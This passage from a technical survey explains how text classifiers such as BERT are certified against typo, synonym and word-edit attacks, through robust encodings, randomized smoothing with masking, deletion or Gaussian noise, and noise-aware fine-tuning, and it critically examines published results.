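However, these savings depend on the special encoder. With ordinary pre-training, smoothing the head and converting the result gave average radii of 0.020, 0.011 and 0.015 on the three datasets. Smoothing the whole model by adding noise to the images gave radii 8 to 20 times as large (0.157, 0.226 and 0.134) for an encoder with the same pre-training. A client whose provider offers only an ordinary encoder would therefore do much better to add noise to the input and accept the extra queries.

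Qu and colleagues also built a version for text. $R is the number of words that an attacker can replace with synonyms, and the provider bounds how far the vector can move using the version of linear relaxation from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis*. They trained an LSTM encoder on SST-2 and a linear classifier on the vectors it produced for IMDB reviews. The average certified radius was 2.517 words, again with two queries per test review.

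This shows that the conversion can work for text, but it's weak evidence about pre-trained language models. SST-2 and IMDB are both sentiment classification datasets, so the encoder had already learned the task during pre-training. Qu and colleagues don't report the text classifier's clean accuracy or compare its radius with another method's. A provider of BERT would have to bound all 768 coordinates of its output through twelve transformer blocks, and verifiers for whole transformers can't yet do this tightly enough when many words change.

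### Merging misspellings before the encoder

If every allowed variant of a text were converted to the same text before it reached BERT, the label couldn't change, however fragile BERT was. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) used this idea against misspellings. The attacker may make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the word's first and last letters unchanged.

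Under these rules, a word with $n \geq 1$ letters between the first and the last has $52n + 26$ versions, including the original, if no inner letter occurs twice in a row. That makes 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable". The sentence "the movie was miserable" therefore has $78 \times 182 \times 78 \times 390 = 431{,}842{,}320$ versions. Jones and colleagues counted an average of $10^{97}$ versions per review in SST-2.

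The encoding sorts common words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent word in its group. A typo that could come from several words gets the replacement for the most frequent of them. Any string that is neither a common word nor a typo of one is replaced with BERT's mask token. The groups stay fixed, and BERT is fine-tuned in the usual way on the encoded text.

Jones and colleagues use a five-word vocabulary as an illustration: "at", "about", "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet". Suppose one group contains "at", "aunt" and "abet", and the other contains "about" and "abrupt". The text "abrupt aunt" has $234 \times 130 = 30{,}420$ versions. Every version of "abrupt" becomes "about" and every version of "aunt" becomes "at", so BERT always receives "about at". Running BERT once gives the label for all 30,420 versions.

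Different typos of "abet" can have different replacements. The typo "aet" could come from "abet" or "at", and it is replaced with "at". The typo "abot" could come from "abet" or "about", and it is replaced with "about", which is more frequent than "abet". A text that contains "abet" once therefore has two possible encodings. If a longer text contains three words with two possible replacements each, and every other word has only one, there are $2^3 = 8$ encodings. The developer runs BERT on all eight. If they all get the same label, that label is certified for every combination of typos.

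This check is exact because every encoding on the list results from some allowed combination of typos, so a wrong label for any of them is a real counterexample. BERT's depth, attention layers and normalization don't matter because the proof uses only BERT's labels. The tokenizer, an obstacle for LipsLev's character-level bounds, doesn't matter either, since BERT never receives the misspelled words.

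Most examples had few encodings. With the better of two ways to form the groups, 66% of SST-2 reviews had only one, as did 25% of examples in RTE, a task about whether one text follows from another. Most examples in both sets had fewer than nine. Across all six tasks, only 0.009% of test examples had more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted these as failures.

### How much to merge

In the small example, "abrupt aunt" and "about at" have the same encoding, so BERT can't distinguish them. Larger groups make the encoding more stable under typos but remove more of the meaning. If all words were in a single group, the classifier would be perfectly robust but useless.

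If each vocabulary word and all its typos must get one replacement, any two words that share a typo must get the same replacement. Words with no typo in common can also end up with the same one. The very common words "at" and "about" do, because each shares a typo with the rare word "abet".

Jones and colleagues compared this strict grouping with one that weighs the two goals. It starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging groups as long as this lowers the cost

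$$(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)| \;+\; \gamma \sum_w \rho(w)\,\|v_w - \mu_w\|^2.$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the word's share of all word occurrences, and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different replacements that the word and its typos can receive. The vector $v_w$ has a 1 in the word's position and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_w$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors in the word's group. The second sum is zero if every word has its own group and grows most when frequent words merge. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2's development set.

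Suppose that "at" makes up 55% of a text collection, "about" 40% and "abet" 5%. If "abet" joins "at" and "about" stays separate, the first sum is 1.05 and the second is about 0.09, which gives an objective value of 0.76. If all three merge, the first sum falls to 1, but the second rises to about 0.54, and the objective value rises to 0.86. Keeping "at" and "about" apart is therefore better because it gives the lower value, even though texts that contain "abet" then have two encodings.

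Across the six tasks, this grouping averaged 76.1% clean accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the strict one. Certified accuracy rose less, from 70.0% to 71.3%, because more texts now had several encodings.

Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who can rearrange all the inner letters of a word but not change them. With the strict grouping, average certified accuracy was 81.4%, more than 11 points higher than for ordinary typos. Chains can't form under this attack because all the words in a group must consist of the same letters. For example, "trial" and "trail" have to merge because each is a rearrangement of the other, and only another rearrangement of those letters could join them.

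They write that the method extends easily to synonyms, but their experiments cover only changes in spelling. Synonyms would probably form chains as well. For example, "great" is close to "good", "good" to "fine" and "fine" to "mediocre", so a strict grouping could merge words that a sentiment classifier has to distinguish.

### Clean and certified accuracy on six tasks

All six tasks used the same groups, and only the fine-tuning of BERT differed. For ordinary BERT, the table shows accuracy after a limited attack, so its true robust accuracy may be lower. For BERT with the encoded text, certified accuracy is the same as true robust accuracy, apart from the few examples with too many encodings to check.

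| Task | Ordinary BERT, clean | Ordinary BERT, after attack | Encoded text, clean | Encoded text, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.8% | 8.7% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 87.7% | 10.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.3% | 17.4% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.6% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 88.6% | 0.7% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
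| RTE (inference) | 71.1% | 1.8% | 59.2% | 49.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 6.6% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

On average, certified accuracy is 14.9 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT. Merging words accounts for 10.1 of these points, and texts with several encodings account for the other 4.8. None of the loss comes from loose bounds, so a better proof method could not recover it. A better encoding might, for example by using the surrounding words to decide which word a typo stands for. Jones and colleagues encode each word separately and leave the use of context to future work.

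The loss of clean accuracy varies a lot between tasks. It was 15.5 points on MNLI but only 3.9 on MRPC and 6.3 on QQP. The last two tasks involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, and merging may do less harm there because identical words still have identical encodings. On RTE, which has two possible answers, a certified accuracy of 49.8% is no better than guessing.

Placing a typo-correction model before BERT gave slightly higher accuracy on clean text, 78.2% on average, but accuracy dropped to 35.3% under the limited attack. Such a model can produce too many different outputs for a developer to check them all, so it gives no comparable guarantee.

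The encoded BERT's 80.7% on SST-2 is also higher than the certified accuracy of Huang and colleagues' character-level network, even though the attacker in Huang's work could replace at most three characters per sentence. The comparison is only rough because the two attackers make different typos, but ordinary fine-tuning of a large pre-trained model did at least as well here as certified training of a small one.

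### What each design requires

| Design | Access to the encoder's weights | Robust pre-training | Known changes | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified head | Not needed | Not needed for the proof | Example rewordings to draw the boxes | Every vector in a box |
| Query to the provider | Needed by the provider only | Needed for a useful radius | A distance for images, synonym lists for text | Every change to the input within the radius |
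| Merged misspellings | Not needed | Not needed | A complete set of rules, fixed before fine-tuning | Every misspelling that the rules allow |

For a developer with an ordinary BERT, only merging misspellings gives a guarantee about the text itself. The developer can also fine-tune the model in any way, including LoRA, full fine-tuning or training a head on a frozen encoder, because the check only needs the label for each encoding.

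A verified head can still be useful when the vectors might change, for example through rounding or transmission errors. Querying a provider's encoder would become more attractive if companies offered text encoders with small provable bounds on how far a change in the text can move the vectors. Such encoders would require the kind of pre-training that has so far made language models much less accurate.

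The main weakness of merging is that the developer has to specify the attacker's options in advance. Jones and colleagues' rules exclude typos that change a word's first or last letter, such as "as" for "was" or "th" for "the". Allowing such typos would link more words, so the developer would have to form new groups, fine-tune BERT again and probably accept a lower clean accuracy.

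## How does randomized smoothing certify a model without bounding its layers?

Merging misspellings gives BERT a guarantee because BERT receives the same text whichever misspelling the attacker chooses. Randomized smoothing relaxes this requirement by randomly changing each text many times and taking a majority vote over the model's predictions on the changed copies. The original text and an attacked version then only need to produce the same copies most of the time. The proof depends on how often the copies can differ and doesn't use what happens inside the model, so it works for a twelve-layer BERT with frozen weights. However, the guarantees are useful only when the random changes are heavy.

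### From votes to a certificate

To certify a movie review, a developer makes several thousand copies of it and changes each one at random, for example by hiding most of its words. The base classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, labels every copy. The smoothed classifier predicts the most common label.

The shares in a sample can differ slightly from the true probabilities, so the developer computes a lower confidence bound on the winning label's probability. If 4,200 of 5,000 copies get the label "positive", the observed share is 84%, and the true probability is at least about 83.1% with 95% confidence.

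The last step compares this bound, $\underline{p}$, with the largest share of votes that an attacker could shift, $\delta$. The review gets a certificate if

$$\underline{p} - \delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.276, "positive" keeps at least 55.5% of the votes under every allowed attack, so the label can't change. If $\delta$ is 0.35, the share might fall to 48.1%, so there is no certificate.

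To find $\delta$, suppose we add the same kind of noise to copies of the original review and of an attacked one, and 72.4% of the noisy copies on each side can be paired with an identical copy on the other. The base classifier gives identical texts the same label, so only the other 27.6% of the votes can change, no matter how well the attack is designed or how fragile the model is.

This argument doesn't use the model's weights, depth or attention layers. The proof is the same whether the developer freezes the encoder, adds LoRA or fine-tunes everything. A model that wasn't trained on such noise may predict almost at random when it is added, so few inputs can be certified, though the certificates that are issued remain valid.

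The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a fine-tuned BERT used as the base classifier has no guarantee when it labels the review directly, without the vote.

The proof can also be loose, because it has to hold for every base classifier that could have produced the same votes, including the most fragile one. In IBP and linear relaxation, the looseness comes instead from errors that build up from layer to layer. *SAFER* proves for synonym sampling that no better bound is possible from the vote shares of the top two labels alone, because some classifier with those shares would lose exactly as many votes as the bound allows. The developer's actual model may be much more robust than the bound guarantees.

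### Sampling synonyms

*SAFER* replaces every word in a copy with a random word from that word's sampling set, which is usually larger than the list of synonyms the attacker may use. Suppose "films" and "movies" each have a sampling set of 100 words, and the two sets share 98 of them. Whichever word appears in the review, its replacement has a 98% chance of being one of the shared words.

For each word $i$, let $o_i$ be the smallest such overlap with any of its synonyms. If the attacker can replace every word in the review, the share of votes for any one label can shift by at most

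$$Q = 1 - \prod_i o_i.$$

An attack might take $Q$ from the winning label and give $Q$ to the runner-up, so the winner's lead must be greater than $2Q$. With 5,000 copies, two labels and 99% confidence, the statistical test in *SAFER* requires the lead to be another 4.6 percentage points larger.

If five words have an overlap of 0.98 and no other word has synonyms, $Q$ is about 0.096 and the lead must exceed 19 points. With 20 such words, it must exceed 66 points. With 35, $2Q$ is greater than 1, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify the prediction.

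Long reviews can still get certificates because many overlaps are exactly 1. *SAFER* chooses a word's sampling set from the group of all words linked to it by a chain of synonyms. If the group has fewer than 100 words, the whole group is the sampling set for every member, so replacing one member with another doesn't change the distribution of copies.

Like the strict grouping that Jones and colleagues used for misspellings, this removes any difference in meaning between the words of a group. Larger sampling sets make this happen more often, as *SAFER*'s results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

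| Maximum size of the sampling set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With 20 words, the model is accurate, but the bound fails for almost a quarter of the reviews. The bound rarely fails with 1,000 words, but the model loses about 21 points of clean accuracy.

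*SAFER* certified BERT at 87.35% accuracy on IMDB, less than four points below the clean accuracy of an ordinary BERT. One attack lowered the ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. *SAFER* kept the encoder frozen and trained only the top layer on randomly changed reviews. IBP training fails with this setup when the encoder's bounds are too wide.

The result on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, is much weaker. *SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the better of two IBP baselines. A classifier that always gave the same answer would reach 20% if the labels were equally common. The 24.92% appears to be for the convolutional network, since the IMDB figure beside it, 81.16%, is that network's. *SAFER* gives no Amazon result for BERT.

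### Gaussian noise on the word vectors

For a ball around the word vectors, the natural noise is a random number from a normal distribution, added to every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed this certificate for images in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and there are two labels, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a winning share of 84% therefore gives a radius of 0.5, and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

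The formula comes from the most fragile base classifier that fits the votes, which has a flat boundary between the labels. If the boundary is at distance $D$ from the input, a noisy copy lands on the correct side with probability $\Phi(D/\sigma)$. An attacker who moves the input a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary lowers this probability to $\Phi((D-r)/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < D$. Solving $\underline{p} = \Phi(D/\sigma)$ for $D$ gives the radius.

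A ball that covers all synonyms in a twenty-word text needs a radius of about 4.5 if each word's vector can move by 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the winning share would have to be 99.9997%, which is too high to establish with a few thousand votes. With $\sigma = 2$, 98.8% is enough, but the noise typically moves a 768-coordinate vector by about 55, while the attacker moves it by at most 1. The model would have to recognize the sentiment almost every time despite this much noise.

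The developer has to add Gaussian noise after the embedding table, so they need access to the word vectors, but the transformer blocks above can remain a black box.

### Hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoided synonym lists by adapting a method that drops most of an image's pixels. Their system, RanMASK, replaces a random selection of words with the mask token used to pre-train BERT and RoBERTa. The certificate covers any replacement of a limited number of words, including with typos or words of opposite meaning, but it does not cover inserted or deleted words.

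Take a text of 50 words in which an attacker changes three. Each copy retains five words and hides the other 45. If all three changed words are hidden, the copy of the attacked text is identical to a copy of the original. This happens with probability

$$\frac{\binom{47}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{45 \times 44 \times 43}{50 \times 49 \times 48} \approx 0.724.$$

At least one changed word is visible in the other 27.6% of copies. A winning share above $0.5 + 0.276 = 0.776$ therefore certifies the text against any three changed words.

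If each copy retains 15 words, only 33.4% of copies hide all three changed words. An attacker might then shift the other 66.6% of the votes, so the winning share would have to exceed 116.6%. A share can't exceed 100%, so this amount of noise can't certify three changes even if every copy gets the correct label.

In general, the changed words must all be hidden in more than half of the copies. For a text of 50 words, this limits how many words the base classifier may see:

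| Words the attacker may change | Most words a copy can retain | Share of the text hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 52% |
| 2 | 14 | 72% |
| 3 | 10 | 80% |
| 5 | 6 | 88% |
| 10 | 3 | 94% |

At these limits, the vote must be nearly unanimous. With ten retained words and three changes, for example, the winning share must exceed 99.6%. A developer who wants to certify texts with less agreement must hide even more words.

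A better language model helps only if it can classify the text from the few words that remain. Higher accuracy on complete texts doesn't relax the limits in the table, which depend only on the noise and the number of changes.

### RanMASK's published radii

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked texts and certified 1,000 test examples from each of two datasets. They used 5,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 95%. The median radius in this table is the largest number of changed words for which they report certificates on at least half of the texts, where misclassified texts count as failures:

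| Share of words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, reported median radius | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

RoBERTa can still identify the topic of a news text with nine out of ten words hidden, because many words point to the same topic. But the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". When more than half of the words are hidden, most masked copies of the text no longer contain it. With 90% hidden, Zeng and colleagues couldn't train a working sentiment classifier on SST-2.

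The reported radii are probably one word too high. When 40% of the words are hidden, a single changed word remains visible in about 60% of the copies, so no vote share can certify even one change. Yet the table lists a median of 1 for both datasets. The printed algorithm would explain this, because it raises the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the best medians should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

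A second problem is that the proof relies on an approximation. Not every copy that shows a changed word voted for the winning label, so the attacker can take away fewer votes than the simple calculation assumes. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply the share of copies that show a changed word by $\beta$, the proportion of those copies that voted for the winner. This is valid if $\beta$ is correct for the words the attacker chooses, but they approximate $\beta$ by the overall winning share, after finding that the two were close when they picked the changed positions at random.

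An attacker doesn't pick positions at random. In the example with 50 words and five retained, suppose that three words carry most of the sentiment. Every copy that shows at least one of them gets the label "positive", and so do 58.6% of the other copies. The total share is

$$0.276 + 0.724 \times 0.586 \approx 0.70.$$

The approximation lowers the required share from 77.6% to 69.1%, so this text gets a certificate. But if the attacker changes those three words and all the exposed copies switch to "negative", only 42.4% of the votes remain positive, and the certificate would be false. The simple rule, which sets $\beta$ to 1, would not have certified this text.

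It is unclear how many of the published certificates depend on this approximation. The approximation doesn't affect the limits on how many words a copy can retain, because more than half of the copies must still hide the attacker's words for any value of $\beta$.

### Why attacks on a vote can mislead

Accuracy under attack is an even weaker substitute for a certificate when the classifier takes a vote over randomized copies of the input. Many attacks try small changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct label. If nearly all copies get the same label, changing one word barely affects the vote shares, so an attack can't use them to find the changes that bring it closer to success.

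In the preprint of the RanMASK paper, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compared voting across the copies with averaging their scores, using BERT on AG News. Under the TextFooler attack, *SAFER*'s method was 78.6% accurate with voting but only 26.1% accurate with averaging. RanMASK, with 90% of the words hidden, was 51.9% accurate with voting and 47.3% with averaging. The ranking of the two methods thus depends on whether the system votes or averages, although *SAFER* also had the advantage of using the same synonym table as the attack. The preprint recommends averaging for such comparisons.

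### Deleting words instead of hiding them

Masking keeps every word in its position, so it can't certify against an inserted word, which shifts all the later ones. Random deletion can certify against insertions because it removes each word independently with a fixed probability and closes the gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copies.

Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and an attacker changes "the film was great" to "the film was not great". The noise deletes "not" in 90% of the copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original sentence. If the winning label had a share $p$ before the attack, it therefore keeps at least $0.9p$. Replacing "great" with "poor" can lower the share by at most 0.1, because the noise deletes either word in 90% of copies. The certificate therefore covers insertions and replacements, even though the noise only deletes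 words.

The same reasoning covers any combination of edits. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, give a bound that, apart from a negligible term, comes to this. If the deletion rate is $q$ and the attacker makes $a$ insertions, $b$ deletions and $c$ replacements, the winning label keeps a share of at least

$$q^{\,a-b}\left(p - 1 + q^{\,b+c}\right).$$

With two labels and a deletion rate of 90%, these are the original shares needed to keep the result above one half:

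| Number of edits | All insertions | All deletions | All replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| 7 | Impossible | 76.1% | Impossible |

The 77.1% for three replacements is close to the 77.6% in the masking example, since both kinds of noise remove 90% of the words.

Inserting "not" also shows a limit of certificates against arbitrary edits. If "the film was great" is certified as positive against one insertion, the smoothed classifier must also label "the film was not great" as positive, which is wrong. Longer reviews usually have plenty of other evidence of their sentiment, so a certificate for one or even five edits is less likely to force a wrong label.

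### Deletion rates that depend on length

Longer texts can also lose a larger share of their words and remain recognizable. At a deletion rate of 90%, a review of 1,000 words still has about 100 words left, which is more than a sentiment classifier usually needs. AdaptDel therefore deletes more from longer texts. For a text of $n$ words, its standard version uses the rate

$$\max\left(0.9,\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

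where $k$ is a tenth of the average text length in the dataset. For IMDB, $k$ is 23. A review of 100 words has a deletion rate of 90%, and a review of 1,000 words has a rate of 97.7%. A unanimous vote could certify the longer review against up to 29 replaced words, compared with six at the fixed rate.

The proof becomes harder because an insertion changes the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. The original and the attacked text can still produce the same copy, but with different probabilities, and the difference depends on how many words the copy retains. AdaptDel's bound assumes the worst arrangement of votes, in which the winning label got its votes from the copies that become rarest after the attack. To find this arrangement, the algorithm sorts the copies by the number of retained words and assigns votes in that order until they add up to the observed share. It repeats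 this for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius, which takes little time because the bound depends only on the lengths of the texts, not their words.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches the training data for the best number of retained words in each group. Huang and colleagues, who are not the group that certified networks with IBP in 2019, tested both versions with RoBERTa on four datasets. Yelp has five labels here, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news. The radius is the average number of word edits covered with 95% confidence, and misclassified texts count as zero:

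| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa, clean | Fixed rate of 90%, clean / radius | AdaptDel, clean / radius | AdaptDel+, clean / radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

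(One table in the paper mislabels the IMDB and SpamAssassin results, but another table with the same figures identifies them.)

AdaptDel's radius was 14% to 32% larger than with the fixed rate, at almost the same clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 12 points lower than ordinary RoBERTa's on Yelp, where the model has to distinguish five degrees of approval, but less than half a point lower on spam. Spam emails seem to contain so many telltale signs that a tenth of the words is enough to identify them.

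AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius on spam and news. Some of this gain may simply come from deleting more words. Huang and colleagues also varied the minimum rate in the standard version:

| Minimum deletion rate | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, mean radius | SpamAssassin, clean accuracy | SpamAssassin, mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.64% | 0.34 | 98.15% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 91.29% | 1.01 | 97.98% | 1.61 |
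| 90% | 87.99% | 2.86 | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| 95% | 85.25% | 4.26 | 97.69% | 11.58 |

With a minimum of 95%, the standard version nearly matches AdaptDel+ on spam and has slightly higher clean accuracy. A fixed rate of 95% would therefore have been a fairer baseline for AdaptDel+ than 90%.

The paper describes the improvement as up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a typical certificate covers. This corresponds to only roughly five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

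The larger radii didn't make the model noticeably harder to attack. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets. On IMDB, accuracy after the attacks was between 48.5% and 66.5% with AdaptDel and between 53% and 69% with the fixed rate. They consider the two broadly comparable, given the small samples. The attacks could change many more words than the two or three covered by an average IMDB certificate.

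## What has to be fine-tuned for smoothing to work?

Randomized smoothing gives a valid certificate with any base classifier, but if the classifier often mislabels noisy copies of an input, the correct label rarely wins the vote by enough to be certified. Developers therefore fine-tune the base classifier on inputs with the same kind of noise. How much of the model has to change seems to depend on the noise. When the noise replaces words with random synonyms, training a new head on a frozen BERT can be enough, while fine-tuning for Gaussian noise on the word vectors took two days. On images, LoRA has done about as well as full fine-tuning, but it's unclear whether this holds for text.

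### Training on noisy copies

Suppose the noise hides 90% of the words in a 50-word review. A certificate against three changed words then requires the winning label to get more than 77.6% of the votes. An ordinary BERT classifier is fine-tuned only on complete reviews. If it labels 65% of the noisy copies correctly, the correct label clearly wins the vote, but the review gets no certificate. If further training raises this share to 85%, the review gets a certificate with the same noise and the same proof. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the proven share from 65% to 85% increases the certified radius from 0.19 to 0.52.

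The training is ordinary fine-tuning with noise added to the inputs. The developer adds random noise to each review in a labelled batch and keeps the original labels. The model classifies the noisy reviews, and the gradient of the usual loss updates whichever weights are trainable. Each review gets fresh noise in every epoch. The noise should match the noise used in the vote, because a model that has learned to classify reviews with 60% of the words hidden may still fail when 90% are hidden.

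Training on random copies is much easier to combine with a pre-trained model than IBP training. The loss contains no bounds that could explode in a deep network, so the developer can train the head, a set of LoRA matrices or the whole model. The loss also fits the certificate well, because the vote depends on how often the model is right about a random copy, and training lowers the average loss over such copies. IBP training, by contrast, has to control the worst case at every layer.

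One weakness of training on noisy text is that the original label may no longer fit. If the only positive word in a review is "love" and the noise hides it, the model is still trained to answer "positive". It then learns to base its answer on words unrelated to sentiment.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier results for a vision transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images after a denoiser has removed most of the noise. Fine-tuning the transformer on these denoised images raised certified accuracy from 76.7% to 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, and from 32.1% to 35.5% at a radius of 1. The gains are small, probably because the denoiser had already made the images look nearly normal. A classifier that receives the noisy images directly should gain more from fine-tuning. The size of this gain is unclear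 for text. For example, all the training methods that Ye and colleagues compared already use altered texts, so their results don't show how many reviews an ordinary BERT would certify.

### How far can synonyms move a text?

Gaussian noise can protect BERT against synonym swaps if the certified radius is at least the greatest distance that any combination of synonyms can move the text. The methods CISS (2022) and UniT compute this distance in different ways.

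As Ye and colleagues describe it, CISS adds noise to latent features, which the network computes from the word vectors. A synonym changes the word vectors, so CISS uses IBP to bound how far this change can move the features. It doesn't need bounds for the layers above the noise.

IBP overestimates the distance even before the first layer. In the two-coordinate example with "films", "movies" and "pictures", the farthest synonym of "films" is "pictures", at a distance of 0.32. But the farthest corner of the box around the three words is 0.36 away, and no word is there. Each layer can then add to this error.

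UniT adds the noise directly to the vectors from BERT's embedding table. The largest possible shift of the whole text there is exactly $\hat{R}$, which combines each word's distance to its farthest synonym. UniT needs no IBP because no layer lies between the synonyms and the noise.

For example, take a text of 100 words that can each move by up to 0.5. The largest total shift is

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5.$$

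With $\sigma = 2$, the certified radius reaches 5 if the winning share is at least $\Phi(5/2)$, or about 0.994. If the IBP bound on the shift were 6 instead of 5, the share would have to be at least 0.9987.

The seemingly small difference between these two shares matters a lot in practice. Ye and colleagues used 9,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. At those settings, a text can keep its certificate with about 33 mislabeled copies if the shift is 5, but with only two if the shift is 6.

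Longer texts are harder to certify. With 200 words, the shift is about 7.1 and the required share is 99.98%, but even a unanimous vote of 9,000 copies proves a share of only 99.92%. The developer would need more copies or more noise.

The formula for $\hat{R}$ also doesn't cover synonyms with more tokens than the original word, because they shift all later rows of the table.

Ye and colleagues compared the two designs on Yelp reviews with two labels and on AG News:

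| Method | Certified accuracy, Yelp | Certified accuracy, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| CISS | 88.60% | 82.47% |
| CISS with UniT's training loss | 89.22% | 82.93% |
| UniT | 91.24% | 84.32% |

Most of UniT's advantage comes from the step between the last two rows, which moves the noise to the embedding table and removes IBP. These results can't separate the effects of the two changes, so IBP's loose bounds may not explain the whole gain.

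### Separate penalties for the encoder and the head

UniT's training loss works with both Gaussian noise and the random synonyms used in *SAFER*. The standard loss depends only on the final label prediction. UniT adds a penalty for large changes in the encoder's output when the text is altered, and a reward when the classification head scores the top label well above the others.

Let $z$ be the encoder's vector for the original text and $z'$ its vector for an altered copy. The encoder's penalty is the distance between them. For the head, the method adds a little Gaussian noise to $z$ and measures the lead $M$ of the correct label over the runner-up. This small noise is only for training and plays no part in the certificate. With the settings that Ye and colleagues chose, the total loss is

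$$\text{classification loss} + \max\bigl(\|z' - z\| - 0.7\,\max(M, 0),\; 0.6\bigr).$$

The larger the lead, the further the encoder's vector can move before the added term rises above its minimum of 0.6. The vector can move by up to 1.3 if the lead is 1, and by up to 2 if the lead is 2. If the head gives the wrong label, the lead counts as zero, and the classification loss has to correct the mistake.

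On IMDB, random synonyms moved the encoder's vector by 1.752 on average after training with the standard loss, and by only 0.382 with the new one. Certified accuracy rose on all four datasets. These results use *SAFER*'s certificate for random synonyms, and PGD and TRADES are two established adversarial training losses:

| Training loss for BERT | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
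| Standard loss, as in *SAFER* | 85.36% | 91.65% | 97.19% | 93.78% |
| PGD | 87.52% | 90.28% | 97.86% | 93.98% |
| TRADES | 86.80% | 90.44% | 97.56% | 93.96% |
| UniT | 89.04% | 93.02% | 97.87% | 94.31% |

The gain over the standard loss is 3.68 points on IMDB and 1.37 on SST-2, but less than a point on the other two datasets. All the IMDB percentages in the table are multiples of 0.08, as they would be for a sample of 1,250 reviews, in which case the IMDB gain would amount to 46 reviews. Ye and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 87.87% for the same IMDB model, which is lower than its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same reviews with the same prediction rule, so the two numbers must come from different tests.

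The encoder's penalty raises certified accuracy more than the head's reward does. On IMDB, certified accuracy was 88.08% with only the penalty and 85.92% with only the reward, which is barely higher than with the standard loss. The penalty has no effect on a frozen encoder, because the encoder's vectors for the two texts never change. This suggests that training the encoder helps even when the noise consists of real words.

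However, a frozen encoder may not be much worse. *SAFER* reached 87.35% on IMDB with only the top layer of BERT trained. Ye and colleagues measured 85.36% for the same loss, apparently with the encoder trained as well. *SAFER*'s result shows that training only the head can produce many certificates when the noise consists of synonyms. The comparison doesn't show that freezing is better, because the two papers may have used different test reviews and synonym lists.

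### Gaussian noise takes much more training

For random synonyms, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, which usually took ten minutes on one GPU. For Gaussian noise, they needed 110 epochs on Yelp and 200 on AG News, and about 48 hours on a faster GPU. On AG News, they trained the model on 24 million noisy texts, 200 for each of the 120,000 training examples.

They also found that CISS-style training for Gaussian noise worked only on datasets with more than 100,000 training examples. IMDB has 25,000 and SST-2 about 67,000, so the comparison of CISS and UniT covers neither dataset. This requirement excludes many people who fine-tune a pre-trained model because they have few labelled examples.

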